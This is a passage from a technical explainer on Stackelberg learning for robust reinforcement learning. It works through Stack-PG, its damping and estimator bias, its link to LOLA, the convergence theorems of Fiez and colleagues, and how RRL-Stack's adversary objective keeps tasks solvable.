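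In a general-sum game the correction persists even when the follower responds perfectly. Let θ be how assertively the protagonist's car drives and ψ how aggressively another driver does, with

J = −½θ² − ψ and J_adv = −½(ψ + θ − 2)².

The other driver's best response is an aggression level of ψ = 2 − θ, so it drives less aggressively when the protagonist is more assertive. The plain gradient is −θ. Following it leads the protagonist to θ = 0, where it meets aggression of 2 and gets a return of −2. The implicit gradient is −θ + 1, because raising θ by 1 lowers ψ by 1, and each unit of ψ reduces the protagonist's return by 1. Following this gradient leads the protagonist to θ = 1, where it meets aggression of 1 and gets a return of −1.5.

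RRL-Stack is general-sum because its adversary is also rewarded for keeping the task solvable. The correction can therefore change where training ends as well as the path it takes.

### Stack-PG, line by line

Huang and colleagues turn the formula into a training algorithm, Stackelberg Policy Gradient (Stack-PG). Each protagonist update has four steps.

1. Take a batch of episodes that the protagonist has played against the current adversary, and a second batch that the oracle agent has played. The oracle agent is a separate policy trained to do as well as possible in the adversary's current environment.
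2. Estimate the first derivatives ∇_θ J and ∇_ψ J and the second derivatives M and H from these episodes.
3. Compute the direction g = ∇_θ J + M(H + λI)⁻¹∇_ψ J, with the estimates in place of the true values. I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the designer chooses.
4. Update θ ← θ + ηg.

The second derivatives come from the same identity as the ordinary policy gradient. Let R be the protagonist's return in an episode, S_θ the sum over time steps of ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t), and S_ψ the matching sum for the adversary's policy and actions. Then

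∇_θ J = E[R S_θ], ∇_ψ J = E[R S_ψ],

∇²_θψ J = E[R S_θ S_ψᵀ], ∇²_ψψ J = E[R(S_ψ S_ψᵀ + ∇_ψ S_ψ)].

Sampled episodes are enough to estimate all four. The oracle agent's return doesn't depend on θ, so its episodes affect H but not M.

These second derivatives are much noisier than the gradient. S_θ sums one random term per time step, so over 1,000 steps it is typically about √1,000, or 32, times as large as a single term. The product S_θS_ψᵀ is typically about 1,000 times as large as a single-step product. Huang and colleagues note that subtracting a state-dependent baseline, an estimate of the expected return from each state, can reduce the variance.

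After the protagonist's update, the adversary takes one policy gradient step using the same two batches, and the oracle agent trains further. The protagonist's batch was collected before its update, so the adversary's step responds to the protagonist's old policy. The algorithm does not train the adversary to a best response to the new policy, so the leader-follower order exists only in the correction term.

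### The damping term and LOLA

Huang and colleagues add λI to the estimated matrix to make it invertible. This works for flat directions, which ReLU networks always have, because an eigenvalue of zero becomes λ. Negative eigenvalues are harder to handle. In the cosine example H = −1, so λ = 1 makes the sum zero and the inverse undefined, and λ = 1.01 inflates the correction to −2. With λ = 2 the correction is −0.02, which at least has the right sign. The damping is safe only if λ is comfortably larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, which changes during training.

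A large λ also changes the opponent response built into the protagonist's update. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue of H, the inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the correction becomes approximately (1/λ)M∇_ψ J. This has the same form as the correction in an earlier method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. LOLA models the opponent's response as a single gradient step with learning rate η_ψ and differentiates through that step. The step is η_ψ∇_ψ J_adv, and its derivative with respect to θ is η_ψMᵀ, so the LOLA correction is η_ψM∇_ψ J. The two updates match when 1/λ = η_ψ. As λ grows further, the modeled step shrinks toward zero and only the plain policy gradient remains.

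Fiez and colleagues make the same connection starting from LOLA, whose update becomes the Stackelberg update when the Newton step H⁻¹ replaces η_ψ. Varying this one factor therefore takes the opponent from responding fully, to taking a small step, to standing still. H = 1 in both games above, so the effect of varying the factor is easy to compute.

| λ | Quadratic game: gradient at θ = 1, ψ = 0 | Two drivers: θ settles at | Two drivers: return |
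|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.625 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.905 |
| no correction | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In the zero-sum quadratic game, damping changes the protagonist's path but not the solution, because the correction at the adversary's best response is zero for every λ. With λ above 3 and an adversary still at ψ = 0, the protagonist moves away from the solution until the adversary catches up. In the two-driver game, damping does move the solution, and heavy damping removes most of what the leader gains by leading. Fiez and colleagues observe that the points LOLA settles at need be neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria, and the middle rows of the table are examples. So in a general-sum game, Stack-PG moves toward a Stackelberg equilibrium only to the extent that λ is small compared with the curvature of the adversary's objective.

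### Unbiased parts, biased product

Huang and colleagues describe their estimates of the first and second derivatives as unbiased, meaning correct on average. The direction g that Stack-PG computes from them is biased even with λ = 0, because the average of an inverse differs from the inverse of an average. Suppose the true H is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The inverse is then 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33. In the quadratic game at θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the correction would average −5.33 instead of −4.

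The bias gets worse as the estimate varies more widely, and the average of the inverse may not exist if the estimate can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The estimates of M, H and ∇_ψ J also share episodes, so their errors are correlated. This adds a second bias, because the average of a product of correlated quantities isn't the product of their averages. Using a separate batch for each factor would remove this second bias but not the bias from inverting the estimate.

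Damping reduces the error from noise but introduces a bias. With λ = 1 in the same example, the damped inverse is 0.67 or 0.4 and averages 0.53, close to its noise-free value of 0.5. But the inverse without noise or damping is 1, so the protagonist underestimates the adversary's response by almost half.

Stack-PG borrows its theory from Fiez and colleagues, whose convergence results assume that the error in the leader's whole gradient estimate averages to zero, given everything that has happened so far. They mention policy gradient learning as an example, and the assumption is reasonable for the follower's ordinary gradient. It fails for a leader that inverts a sampled matrix, so the guarantees don't apply to Stack-PG as written, although large batches bring it closer to meeting their conditions.

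### The cost and the ways round it

Huang and colleagues say that the computation needed for the Hessian, H, grows with the square of the number of policy parameters, and warn that it could be prohibitively slow for large networks. The computation needed to invert H by standard methods grows roughly with the cube of that number. An adversary with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 2 outputs has about 5,000 parameters, so H has 25 million entries and direct inversion takes about 10¹¹ operations, which is feasible. With a million parameters, H would have 10¹² entries and fill 4 terabytes in single precision. The size of H depends only on the adversary, so inversion can remain feasible with a large protagonist if the adversary is small.

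Conjugate gradient avoids computing the inverse by solving (H + λI)x = ∇_ψ J through successive approximation. Each round needs only the product of H with a vector v. Estimating that product from sampled episodes takes little computation, because S_ψᵀv is a single number and S_ψS_ψᵀv is S_ψ multiplied by that number. The program never has to store H or M. The method requires H + λI to be positive definite, and the bias of the estimated H carries over into the solution. Huang and colleagues name conjugate gradient as a remedy, along with a minimal residual method, and leave both to future work.

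The leader can also unroll the follower's learning by simulating k of the follower's gradient steps and differentiating its own return through all of them. LOLA is close to the case k = 1. Fiez and colleagues discuss unrolling in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They argue that as k grows, the points where training can stop become those of the Stackelberg update. Unrolling needs no inverse, but it uses more memory as k grows. In reinforcement learning, each simulated step also needs the adversary's gradient at parameters it hasn't reached yet, which requires running more episodes or reweighting old ones.

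The leader could also skip the correction and let the adversary learn faster. By the envelope theorem, this works in a zero-sum game if the adversary gets close enough to its best response. The next table compares the two approaches in the quadratic game, starting from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, with an adversary learning rate of 0.1. The correct gradient is −3.

| Adversary steps | Plain gradient after real steps | Gradient through simulated steps |
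|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | −0.64 | −1.61 |
| 10 | −1.61 | −2.51 |
| 50 | −2.98 | −3.00 |

In this game, differentiating through five simulated adversary steps gives the protagonist the same gradient as taking ten real steps. More generally, k simulated steps match 2k real ones exactly, because differentiating through the steps squares the fraction of the adversary's lag that remains. In a zero-sum game, anticipation therefore saves adversary steps, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how much computation those steps take. A designer who can run many adversary updates for every protagonist update gets nearly the same gradient without second derivatives.

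That substitution fails in general-sum games. In the two-driver game, the plain gradient is −θ however long the other driver trains, so the protagonist still settles at θ = 0 with a return of −2. This qualifies Garrido-Merchán's view that an adversary trained to convergence makes the protagonist a Stackelberg leader. Outside zero-sum games, the protagonist must also account for the adversary's response in its own gradient.

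In Fiez and colleagues' method, the leader follows the implicit gradient, and its learning rate shrinks relative to the follower's, so the follower has in effect already settled when the leader updates. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues train all agents at the same learning rate, and the adversary takes one step for each of the protagonist's. Their method, Stack-PG, therefore depends much more on the accuracy of its correction.

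A further group of methods gets by with first derivatives, at the price of assumptions about the follower. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, compare five earlier hypergradient methods, of which only one needs second derivatives. The method they build on gives the follower a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping its actions random. The follower's best response then has a closed form. If a is the leader's action, which the follower sees, and b the follower's, the probability of b in state s is

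exp((Q_F(s,a,b) − V_F(s,a))/β),

where Q_F is the follower's expected future reward if it takes b, V_F is its value before it chooses, and β sets the size of the bonus. Differentiating the logarithm shows directly how the response shifts with θ, with no matrix to invert. Up to a constant factor, the leader's gradient is

E[ Q_L ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) + (1/β) B_L ∇_θ Q_F ].

Q_L is the leader's expected future reward, and B_L is how much better b is for the leader than the follower's average action in that situation. The second term makes actions that help the leader more valuable to the follower. It serves the same purpose as MH⁻¹∇_ψ J, but for a follower that can choose any probabilities in every state, which a neural adversary can do only approximately. The entropy bonus also makes the follower's best response unique, so there are no ties. In robust training, an adversary with this bonus no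 longer plays a strictly zero-sum game, so some correction remains even at its best response.

### A follower whose reward the leader doesn't know

All five earlier methods require the follower's true reward function. The designer of a robust training scheme knows this function because they wrote the adversary's reward, but a self-driving car that must anticipate human drivers has no access to theirs. Kusaka and colleagues address this black-box case, in which the leader observes only the follower's trajectories.

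The leader can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the follower's reward function from its behaviour, but many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Suppose the follower receives 5 points, discounted by one step, for entering a room and loses 5 for leaving. These rewards cancel over any visit, so the best route stays the same, but the follower's value inside the room is now 5 points lower. This kind of change, known as potential-based shaping, doesn't affect ordinary policy gradients. It does bias the hypergradient by an arbitrary amount, because the hypergradient uses the follower's values to predict how the follower will react.

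Kusaka and colleagues use the leader's changes during training to infer the follower's reward. Each update to the leader's policy alters the dynamics the follower faces, and a wrong reward function that fits the follower's behaviour under one set of dynamics will usually fail under another. They prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the dynamics have varied enough, combining the estimates from successive updates identifies the reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect the hypergradient, and any remaining error in the weights causes at most a proportional error in the hypergradient.

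With finite data, the method discards the directions in which the observed behaviour carries almost no information. Its convergence proof assumes the estimates are independent, but in the implemented algorithm they aren't. An extended proof drops that assumption, but it applies to a modified version that computes its projections from earlier or separate data.

They test the method, Reward-Estimated Hypergradient (RE-HG), against a benchmark that knows the true rewards and dynamics. In the simplest task, the leader earns a point whenever the follower moves from state 0 to state 1, and the follower wants to go on from there to state 2. At state 1 the leader can force the follower back, and the follower then loses a point. A leader that ignores the follower's response learns to force it back almost every time, so the follower goes straight to state 2 instead and the leader earns nothing. RE-HG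 and the benchmark both learn to let the follower pass, and earn much more. The shortcuts in the previous section use a fast adversary, which wouldn't have helped the leader that ignores the follower's response, because its follower was already responding optimally.

In the second task, the leader sets insulation and airflow in a building with eight zones, and the follower runs the heating and cooling. A variant that infers the reward only once, at the start, had gradient norms of about 10⁷, against about 10 for RE-HG, and ended with a clearly lower return. RE-HG also achieved a higher return than the benchmark, whose exact gradients reached about 10³. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to smoothing rather than accuracy. RE-HG had inferred a less steep reward than the true one, while the benchmark's response term dominated its gradient and led it to a poor local optimum. Lower learning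 rates, gradient clipping and a scaled-down response term didn't eliminate the difference in return. An exact implicit gradient can therefore lead to a worse result than an approximate one when the follower's reward is steep.

The third task comes closest to robust control, but with the roles reversed, since the disturbing player moves first. The follower tries to hold a linear system at a target, and the leader interferes to make it oscillate around a different point. RE-HG performed about as well as the benchmark, and for most of training its gradient pointed in almost the same direction as the benchmark's. Kusaka and colleagues did only three to five training runs per task, and none of the tasks trains a protagonist to withstand a learned adversary.

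RE-HG still needs a simulator or a model of the dynamics, but robust training takes place in simulation, so this requirement is easy to meet. RE-HG's theory also requires the follower to respond optimally after every leader update. This is as unrealistic in robust training as it is for Stack-PG, whose adversary takes one step at a time.

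## Does the ordering remove cycling?

Near a solution of a zero-sum game, the implicit gradient removes cycling if its derivatives are exact. Plain gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can often avoid this cycling too, if the adversary learns fast enough. In general-sum games, including RRL-Stack, the theory is weaker and cycling remains possible.

### How gradient players come to circle

In the matrix game of two gaits, the players cycled because each responded to the other's last choice. Gradient players do something similar in small steps. The quadratic game J = ½θ² − 2θψ + ½ψ² has its Stackelberg point at θ = ψ = 0. Under simultaneous GDA, the protagonist moves in the direction θ − 2ψ and the adversary in the direction 2θ − ψ. A positive θ pushes ψ up, a large ψ pushes θ below zero, a negative θ pushes ψ down, and a negative ψ pushes θ back up.

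The Jacobian of the update collects these influences in a matrix. Its entries are the derivatives of both directions with respect to both parameters, here

K = [ 1 −2 ; 2 −1 ],

with a semicolon between the rows. The top right entry is the effect of ψ on the protagonist's movement, and the bottom left entry is the effect of θ on the adversary's. The eigenvalues of K describe the motion near the solution. A negative real part means that the players approach it and a positive one that they leave it, while the imaginary part gives the speed at which they circle it. Here the eigenvalues are ±1.73i. They have no real part, so players taking infinitely small steps would circle forever.

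Steps of finite size turn the cycle into an outward spiral. A step with learning rate η multiplies the players' displacement from equilibrium by 1 + ημ, where μ is an eigenvalue. With η = 0.1, this factor is 1 ± 0.173i, which has magnitude √1.03, or about 1.015. Each step moves in a straight line while the orbit curves, so it lands slightly outside the orbit.

The table compares four updates that start from θ = 1 and ψ = 0, with a protagonist learning rate of 0.1.

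| Update | Factor per step | Steps per full turn | Distance from the solution after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1.015 | 37 | 1.88 |
| Alternating GDA | 0.995 | 36 | 0.70 |
| Simultaneous GDA, adversary four times faster | 0.906 | 18 | 0.017 |
| Implicit gradient | 0.7 and 0.9 | no rotation | 0.005 |

In alternating GDA, the adversary responds to the protagonist's new position rather than its old one, and this change alone turns the outward spiral into a slow inward one. RARL alternates its updates, so 0.995 is the fairer baseline for this game. Against that baseline, the main benefit of the Stackelberg ordering appears to be much faster convergence rather than preventing divergence.

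### Why the implicit gradient stops the rotation

For any number of parameters, write A, B and C for the second derivatives of J as before: A for the protagonist's curvature, C for the adversary's, and B for the interaction. The Jacobian of GDA in a zero-sum game is

K = [ A B ; −Bᵀ −C ].

The two interaction blocks have opposite signs because one player maximizes the return that the other minimizes. Each player's movement affects the other's, and this feedback produces the rotation.

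In a zero-sum game, the implicit gradient from the previous section becomes ∇_θ J − BC⁻¹∇_ψ J. To see how it depends on the adversary, differentiate it with respect to ψ at a point where both gradients are zero. The first term contributes B. The second contributes −BC⁻¹C, which is −B, and the two cancel. BC⁻¹ may itself vary with ψ, but that variation comes multiplied by ∇_ψ J, which is zero at the solution. The Jacobian is therefore

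K = [ S 0 ; −Bᵀ −C ], with S = A − BC⁻¹Bᵀ.

The zero means that a small displacement of the adversary no longer moves the protagonist. The adversary still reacts to the protagonist, but the influence runs one way, so there is no loop. The matrix is block-triangular, so its eigenvalues are those of its diagonal blocks, S and −C. Both blocks are symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues, so the dynamics do not rotate.

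The eigenvalues are all negative exactly when S ≺ 0 and C ≻ 0, the conditions for a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues therefore conclude that in zero-sum games these equilibria are the only resting points that attract the implicit gradient. Simultaneous GDA, however, can settle at points that are neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

In the quadratic game, the Jacobian becomes [ −3 0 ; 2 −1 ]. The protagonist's parameter shrinks by 30% at each step whatever the adversary does. The adversary's parameter rises from 0 to 0.42 over the first five steps as the adversary responds, then decays towards zero without crossing it.

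Stack-PG damps the adversary's curvature by adding λI before inverting it, so the second term no longer equals −B and the cancellation is no longer exact. In the quadratic game, rotation returns once λ exceeds about 0.15. At λ = 1 the players spiral inward by a factor of 0.911 per step, and above λ ≈ 12.3 they spiral outward, as they do with no correction. Raising λ to limit the effect of noisy estimates therefore sacrifices some of the stability that the correction was meant to provide.

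General-sum games spoil it too. Suppose that pushing costs the adversary effort and that the protagonist gains nothing from that cost:

J = −2θψ and J_adv = 2θψ − ½ψ².

The implicit gradient is −4θ − 2ψ, which still depends on ψ. The eigenvalues are −2.5 ± 1.32i, so the players still rotate around the solution at zero as they approach it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the correction makes them converge much faster, multiplying their distance from the solution by about 0.76 per step, compared with 0.97 for simultaneous GDA.

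The players cycle in this game only because the adversary lags behind the leader. If the adversary reached its best response r(θ) before every leader update, the leader would be climbing a single function, J(θ, r(θ)). Each sufficiently small step would increase that function, so the leader could not revisit an earlier θ. This also holds in general-sum games, as long as r(θ) is smooth.

### What the convergence theorems assume

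Fiez and colleagues turn this picture into theorems for noisy gradients. Their main result concerns a follower that takes ordinary gradient steps while the leader follows the implicit gradient. In a zero-sum game, the pair converges to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium with probability 1, provided that the parameters stay bounded and several conditions hold:

- The gradients vary smoothly, and the errors in their estimates average to zero.
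- Both learning rates shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the players can still travel any distance.
- The leader's learning rate shrinks faster than the follower's, so that τ, the follower's rate divided by the leader's, grows without limit.
- For every θ, the follower's learning leads to a single response from any starting point, and the leader's objective J(θ, r(θ)) likewise leads to a single point.

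The last condition is very strong for a neural network. Fiez and colleagues therefore also prove a local version, which requires only that the players start close enough to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium and that the follower's curvature is invertible there. The local version gives no way to tell in advance whether a starting point is close enough.

The requirement on τ is also hard to meet. In one of their simulations, the leader's learning rate at update k is 1/k and the follower's is 1/k^(2/3). The follower's rate is therefore 10 times the leader's after 1,000 updates and 100 times the leader's after a million, by which time the leader's rate has fallen to a millionth of its initial value.

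Some of this separation is unnecessary near a zero-sum solution. Speeding up the follower by a factor of τ multiplies the bottom row of the block-triangular Jacobian by τ, which multiplies the eigenvalues of −C by τ and does not change those of S. With exact derivatives and small enough steps, players starting nearby therefore converge to the solution whatever the ratio of their step sizes. The theorem requires a growing ratio because it also covers the approach to the solution, when the follower must adapt to a changing leader.

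The results are weaker for general-sum games. Fiez and colleagues prove that if the players come near a stable differential Stackelberg equilibrium, they will with high probability stay within a small distance of it after finitely many steps. They also note that the players may settle at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria, and that the dynamics may have periodic orbits. The theorems therefore do not rule out cycling in general-sum games, and Fiez and colleagues base their claim that the correction removes it there on experiments.

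They check the theory on a textbook market in which two firms choose how much to produce. The implicit gradient leads to the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the leader's profit is 1,058 by the game's formulas, and ordinary gradient play leads to the Nash equilibrium, where it is 940. Both updates converge, so the example shows that they reach different equilibria but doesn't show whether either one prevents cycling.

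Training can also converge to a poor commitment. In the cosine game from Jin and colleagues, J = cos ψ − 0.2θψ, the best commitment is θ = 0, where ψ = π and ψ = −π are equally good for the adversary. Suppose the players start at θ = 0 and ψ = π, and the adversary searches only locally. The protagonist's gradient is then negative and stays negative, so θ moves steadily to its lower limit of −1. The return there is about −0.39 against the adversary from training, but an adversary near ψ = −π would reduce it to about −1.65. Although the run does not cycle, it leaves the protagonist more fragile than it was at θ = 0, where its return could not fall below −1.

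### A faster adversary without the correction

Letting the follower learn faster can also make plain GDA respect the order of play. Jin and colleagues showed that as the learning-rate ratio τ goes to infinity, the points that attract GDA become exactly the differential Stackelberg equilibria. An infinite ratio can't be used in practice, but Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, prove that a finite one is enough. If both gradients are zero at a point and S and C are invertible there, the point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if there is a finite threshold τ* such that it attracts GDA at every ratio above τ*. With suitable learning rates, the result extends to discrete steps and noisy gradients.

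With one parameter per player, the Jacobian's trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is A − τC. The trace has to be negative, so if A is positive, the threshold is τ* = A/C. A positive A means that the protagonist would gain by moving away if the adversary stood still, so the adversary has to react quickly enough to remove that gain. In the quadratic game, A and C are both 1, so τ* = 1. Equal learning rates are therefore on the boundary, which is why the players circled without approaching or leaving.

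Fiez and Ratliff give an example with two parameters per player in which a Stackelberg equilibrium repels GDA at equal learning rates but attracts it once the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader. This threshold matches the formula, because the leader's curvature is twice the follower's in one direction of the game. Differential Nash equilibria attract GDA at every ratio of learning rates.

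A fast follower also destabilises points where the players should not stop. In a second example, one of the adversary's parameters is at its worst value instead of its best. At equal learning rates, the protagonist's pull towards the point keeps both players there. When the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the protagonist, it moves away from the point. Fiez and Ratliff prove that every point that attracts GDA at equal rates but is not a differential Stackelberg equilibrium becomes unstable at some finite ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the protagonist's.

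In the quadratic game, the players converge once τ exceeds 1, but they keep spiraling until τ exceeds 7 + √48, or about 13.9. At τ = 14, with the protagonist's learning rate still 0.1, the factors per step are 0.3 and 0.4, so the players converge faster than with the implicit gradient at equal rates, where the factors are 0.7 and 0.9. Above τ ≈ 24.7, the adversary's steps are so long that it overshoots by more each time, and the players diverge.

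The benefit of the implicit gradient in this game depends on how fast the adversary can safely learn. The learning rate of 1.4 needed for τ = 14 is harmless with exact gradients but probably not with noisy ones. If the adversary's rate cannot exceed 0.1, the designer has to create the separation by slowing the protagonist down. Simultaneous GDA then multiplies the error by about 0.954 per step at best, so a hundredfold reduction takes nearly 100 steps. With the implicit gradient, the factor is 0.9 and the same reduction takes 44 steps, although each step requires more computation.

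The exact implicit gradient also spares the designer from guessing the threshold ratio τ*. Fiez and Ratliff show how to calculate τ* from the second derivatives at the equilibrium, but a designer who doesn't yet know the equilibrium can't do that calculation. The threshold can be high. In the game J = ½θ² − 0.2θψ + 0.01ψ² it is 50, because the return is nearly flat in the adversary's parameter. The exact implicit gradient pulls the protagonist towards the solution at any ratio, but flat directions in the adversary's objective are hard for this method too. It has to divide by the same small curvature, 0.02, and an error of 0.01 in estimating that number could double the correction.

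The difference is greatest when the curvature vanishes. In the zero-sum game J = −2θψ, the eigenvalues of GDA are purely imaginary at every τ, so speeding up the adversary makes the players circle faster but never settle. Alternating the updates keeps them on a closed orbit. The exact implicit gradient is undefined because it would divide by zero, but with damping λ between about 0.2 and 10 and a learning rate of 0.1, the players converge. Of the zero-sum examples here, this one gives the clearest reason to compute second derivatives.

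### Experiments with generative adversarial networks

Fiez and colleagues tested the implicit gradient on generative adversarial networks, where training often cycles. The leader was the generator, which produces data, and the follower was the discriminator, which classifies data as real or generated.

In the simplest experiment, a linear generator had to learn the covariance matrix of a Gaussian distribution in 3, 9 or 25 dimensions. The discriminator was a quadratic function with a penalty on large parameters. Under simultaneous gradient descent the parameters cycled, while the implicit gradient reached the equilibrium in fewer iterations. Both learning rates began at 0.015 and decayed so slowly that after 10,000 updates the follower's was only about 10% higher than the leader's. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the correction in the implicit gradient, not from the separation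 of timescales that the theorem requires.

Fiez and colleagues attribute the result to the real eigenvalues of the zero-sum case and take it as evidence that the correction cancels rotation in general-sum games too. The penalty on the discriminator makes this game general-sum, but in a one-dimensional version with a variance of 1 and a penalty weight of 1, the eigenvalues are −2.5 ± 1.32i, the same as in the game with the penalized push. Strong damping of the rotation would explain the plots just as well as complete removal would. The penalty also gives the discriminator the same curvature in every direction, so the follower's matrix is easy to invert, unlike that of most networks.

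Two further experiments trained small neural networks to imitate a mixture of bell curves. With four curves arranged in a diamond, simultaneous descent and the implicit gradient both converged to good generators and ended near a point that passed the Stackelberg test but not the Nash test. With eight curves in a circle and a learning rate four times as high, simultaneous descent cycled and performed poorly until its learning rates had decayed, while the implicit gradient quickly came close to the true distribution. The objective and the activation function also changed between the two experiments, so they don't show exactly what triggered the cycling, but the implicit gradient did work at a learning rate that was too high for simultaneous descent.

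The largest test generated handwritten digits using networks with millions of parameters, according to Fiez and colleagues. After 2,900 batches the digits looked realistic. This run used a regularisation of 5,000 in the follower's inverse, compared with 1 in the diamond experiment. Fiez and colleagues justify the increase by the size of the discriminator. But if the discriminator's curvature is much smaller than 5,000 in most directions, the correction accounts for very little of the follower's response. The run shows that the computation is feasible at this scale, as intended, but it provides little evidence about cycling.

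A faster discriminator also helps. Fiez and Ratliff used plain GDA to train networks on the standard photo datasets CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They report that tuning τ, together with a gradient penalty and averaging parameters over time, markedly improved a standard measure of image quality. They also found a trade-off between τ and the strength of the penalty. These two sets of experiments used different tasks, so they don't show which method is better. A direct comparison would use the best τ for plain GDA and give both methods the same computing time.

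### Do the guarantees reach robust reinforcement learning?

Huang and colleagues write that Stack-PG has "known convergence and stability guarantees", which they attribute to the Stackelberg learning dynamics "under sufficient regularity conditions". They also give a numerical example in which those dynamics converge and GDA does not. In the MAGICS paper, Wang and colleagues discuss the same work and respond that such methods "typically lack provable convergence guarantees". The guarantees Huang and colleagues cite are for the idealised dynamics, for which Fiez and colleagues did prove convergence, while Wang and colleagues are describing the methods used in practice. The question is whether Stack-PG, as Huang and colleagues ran it, meets the conditions of the proof.

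The strong result for zero-sum games does not cover games in which α, the weight on harming the protagonist, is below 1. These games are general-sum because the rest of the adversary's reward comes from the oracle agent's return. Huang and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their motorway task. The two contributions to the Jacobian that cancel in a zero-sum game generally do not cancel here, because the oracle term changes the adversary's curvature but not the protagonist's return. The protagonist's return also still has a nonzero gradient in ψ at the adversary's best response, so the term that vanished in the zero-sum case remains.

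Huang and colleagues trained all agents with the same learning rate, while the theorem needs τ to grow without limit. Near a zero-sum solution the ratio would not matter, but in a general-sum game it can decide whether training converges. Consider

J = θψ − ψ² and J_adv = 2θψ − ½ψ².

The adversary's best response is ψ = 2θ, so the leader's return is −2θ² and its best commitment is θ = 0. The implicit gradient is 2θ − 3ψ. At equal learning rates the eigenvalues are 0.5 ± 1.94i, so the players spiral away from the Stackelberg equilibrium even though every derivative is exact. In continuous time, they converge only if the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the leader. This artificial game doesn't show that RRL-Stack behaves the same way, but it does show that the argument has a gap when the learning rates are equal.

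The effective ratio of learning rates may also differ from the nominal one. The convergence theorems are for plain gradient steps, but Huang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Two agents with the same nominal rate can therefore move at quite different speeds relative to their gradients, and the ratio can drift during training.

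Neural policies also violate the curvature condition, so the theorems for the implicit gradient and GDA do not cover them. Some flat directions are harmless. For example, rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit changes neither player's return. A flat direction that affects the protagonist's incentives is more serious, because it reproduces the endless cycling of J = −2θψ. Damping makes the correction computable in both cases but reintroduces rotation. The bias from inverting a sampled matrix, described in the previous section, violates another condition.

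The requirement to start near an equilibrium may be the hardest to satisfy. Training begins with random networks, and the theorems do not guarantee that the players will come close enough to one for the local argument to apply. Wu and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found RARL unstable even in linear-quadratic control.

Wang and colleagues are right that Stack-PG, as an algorithm, has no convergence proof. A proof would have to cover a biased leader gradient, a damped inverse and a general-sum adversary that learns at the same rate as the protagonist. The theorems that Huang and colleagues cite cover none of these, so the evidence for Stack-PG's stability has to come from its training curves. For their own method, Wang and colleagues run GDA between the two policies, with the adversary learning faster, and prove local convergence.

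## What keeps the adversary from becoming too strong?

Letting the protagonist lead does not weaken the adversary. In the zero-sum Stackelberg game that Huang and colleagues start from, the adversary still responds with the worst environment it can produce, so it can only be restrained through its objective or through limits on its powers.

### Rewarding the adversary for solvable tasks

In RRL-Stack, Huang and colleagues change the objective. Their adversary maximises

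J_adv(θ,ψ) = −αJ(θ,ψ) + (1−α)V*(ψ),

where V*(ψ) is the highest return that any policy could earn in the environment ψ creates, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. An impossible task has a low V*, so the adversary pays a price for creating one. The idea comes from a criterion in economics, alpha-maxmin expected utility, which mixes a pessimistic and an optimistic valuation of an uncertain prospect.

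With α = 1 the second term disappears and the game is zero-sum again. With α = 0 the adversary ignores the protagonist and creates whichever environment allows the highest return. With α = 0.5 the adversary maximises half of V* − J, which is the protagonist's regret. Huang and colleagues say the method closest to theirs is PAIRED (Dennis et al., 2020), which replaces the return in the game's objective with regret.

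Suppose the adversary can choose among three environments. The last three columns show its objective for three values of α.

| Environment | Protagonist's return | Best attainable return | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 0.5 | −7.1 |
| Hard but solvable | 3 | 9 | 7.8 | 3 | −1.8 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objective is 10 − 19α in the easy environment, 9 − 12α in the hard one and 0 in the unsolvable one. The adversary therefore picks the easy environment if α is below 1/7, the hard one if α is between 1/7 and 3/4, and the unsolvable one if α is above 3/4. The protagonist gets useful practice only in the middle range.

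### Why one half is a special value

The middle range shrinks as the protagonist learns. If the protagonist's return in the hard environment rises from 3 to h, the adversary's objective there falls to 9(1−α) − αh. The next table shows when the adversary leaves the hard environment, with the protagonist's return in the easy one held at 9.

| α | Adversary leaves the hard environment when h exceeds | It moves to |
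|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7.5 | easy |
| 0.5 | 8 | easy |
| 0.6 | 6 | unsolvable |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | unsolvable |

With α = 0.6, the protagonist's progress stops at 6 out of a possible 9, because the adversary then switches to a task from which the protagonist learns nothing. In general, once the protagonist performs optimally in every environment, J equals V* and the adversary's objective becomes (1−2α)V*. The adversary then favors the environment with the lowest attainable return if α is above one half, as a zero-sum adversary would, and the one with the highest if α is below one half. At exactly one half, it has no preference. Adding the same constant to every return does not change these comparisons.

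Huang and colleagues argue that their adversary must find harder environments as the protagonist masters the current one. By this calculation, doing so is safe only up to α = 0.5. This limit fits their lunar-landing experiment, where agents were robust at α = 0.4 and 0.5 but overly conservative at 0.6.

In practice the adversary follows the gradient of J_adv rather than comparing a list of environments, so it could stay near a solvable environment even when an unsolvable one elsewhere would give it a higher return. It could also get stuck in an unsolvable region, where both returns are flat and there is no gradient to follow.

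### The oracle agent and its errors

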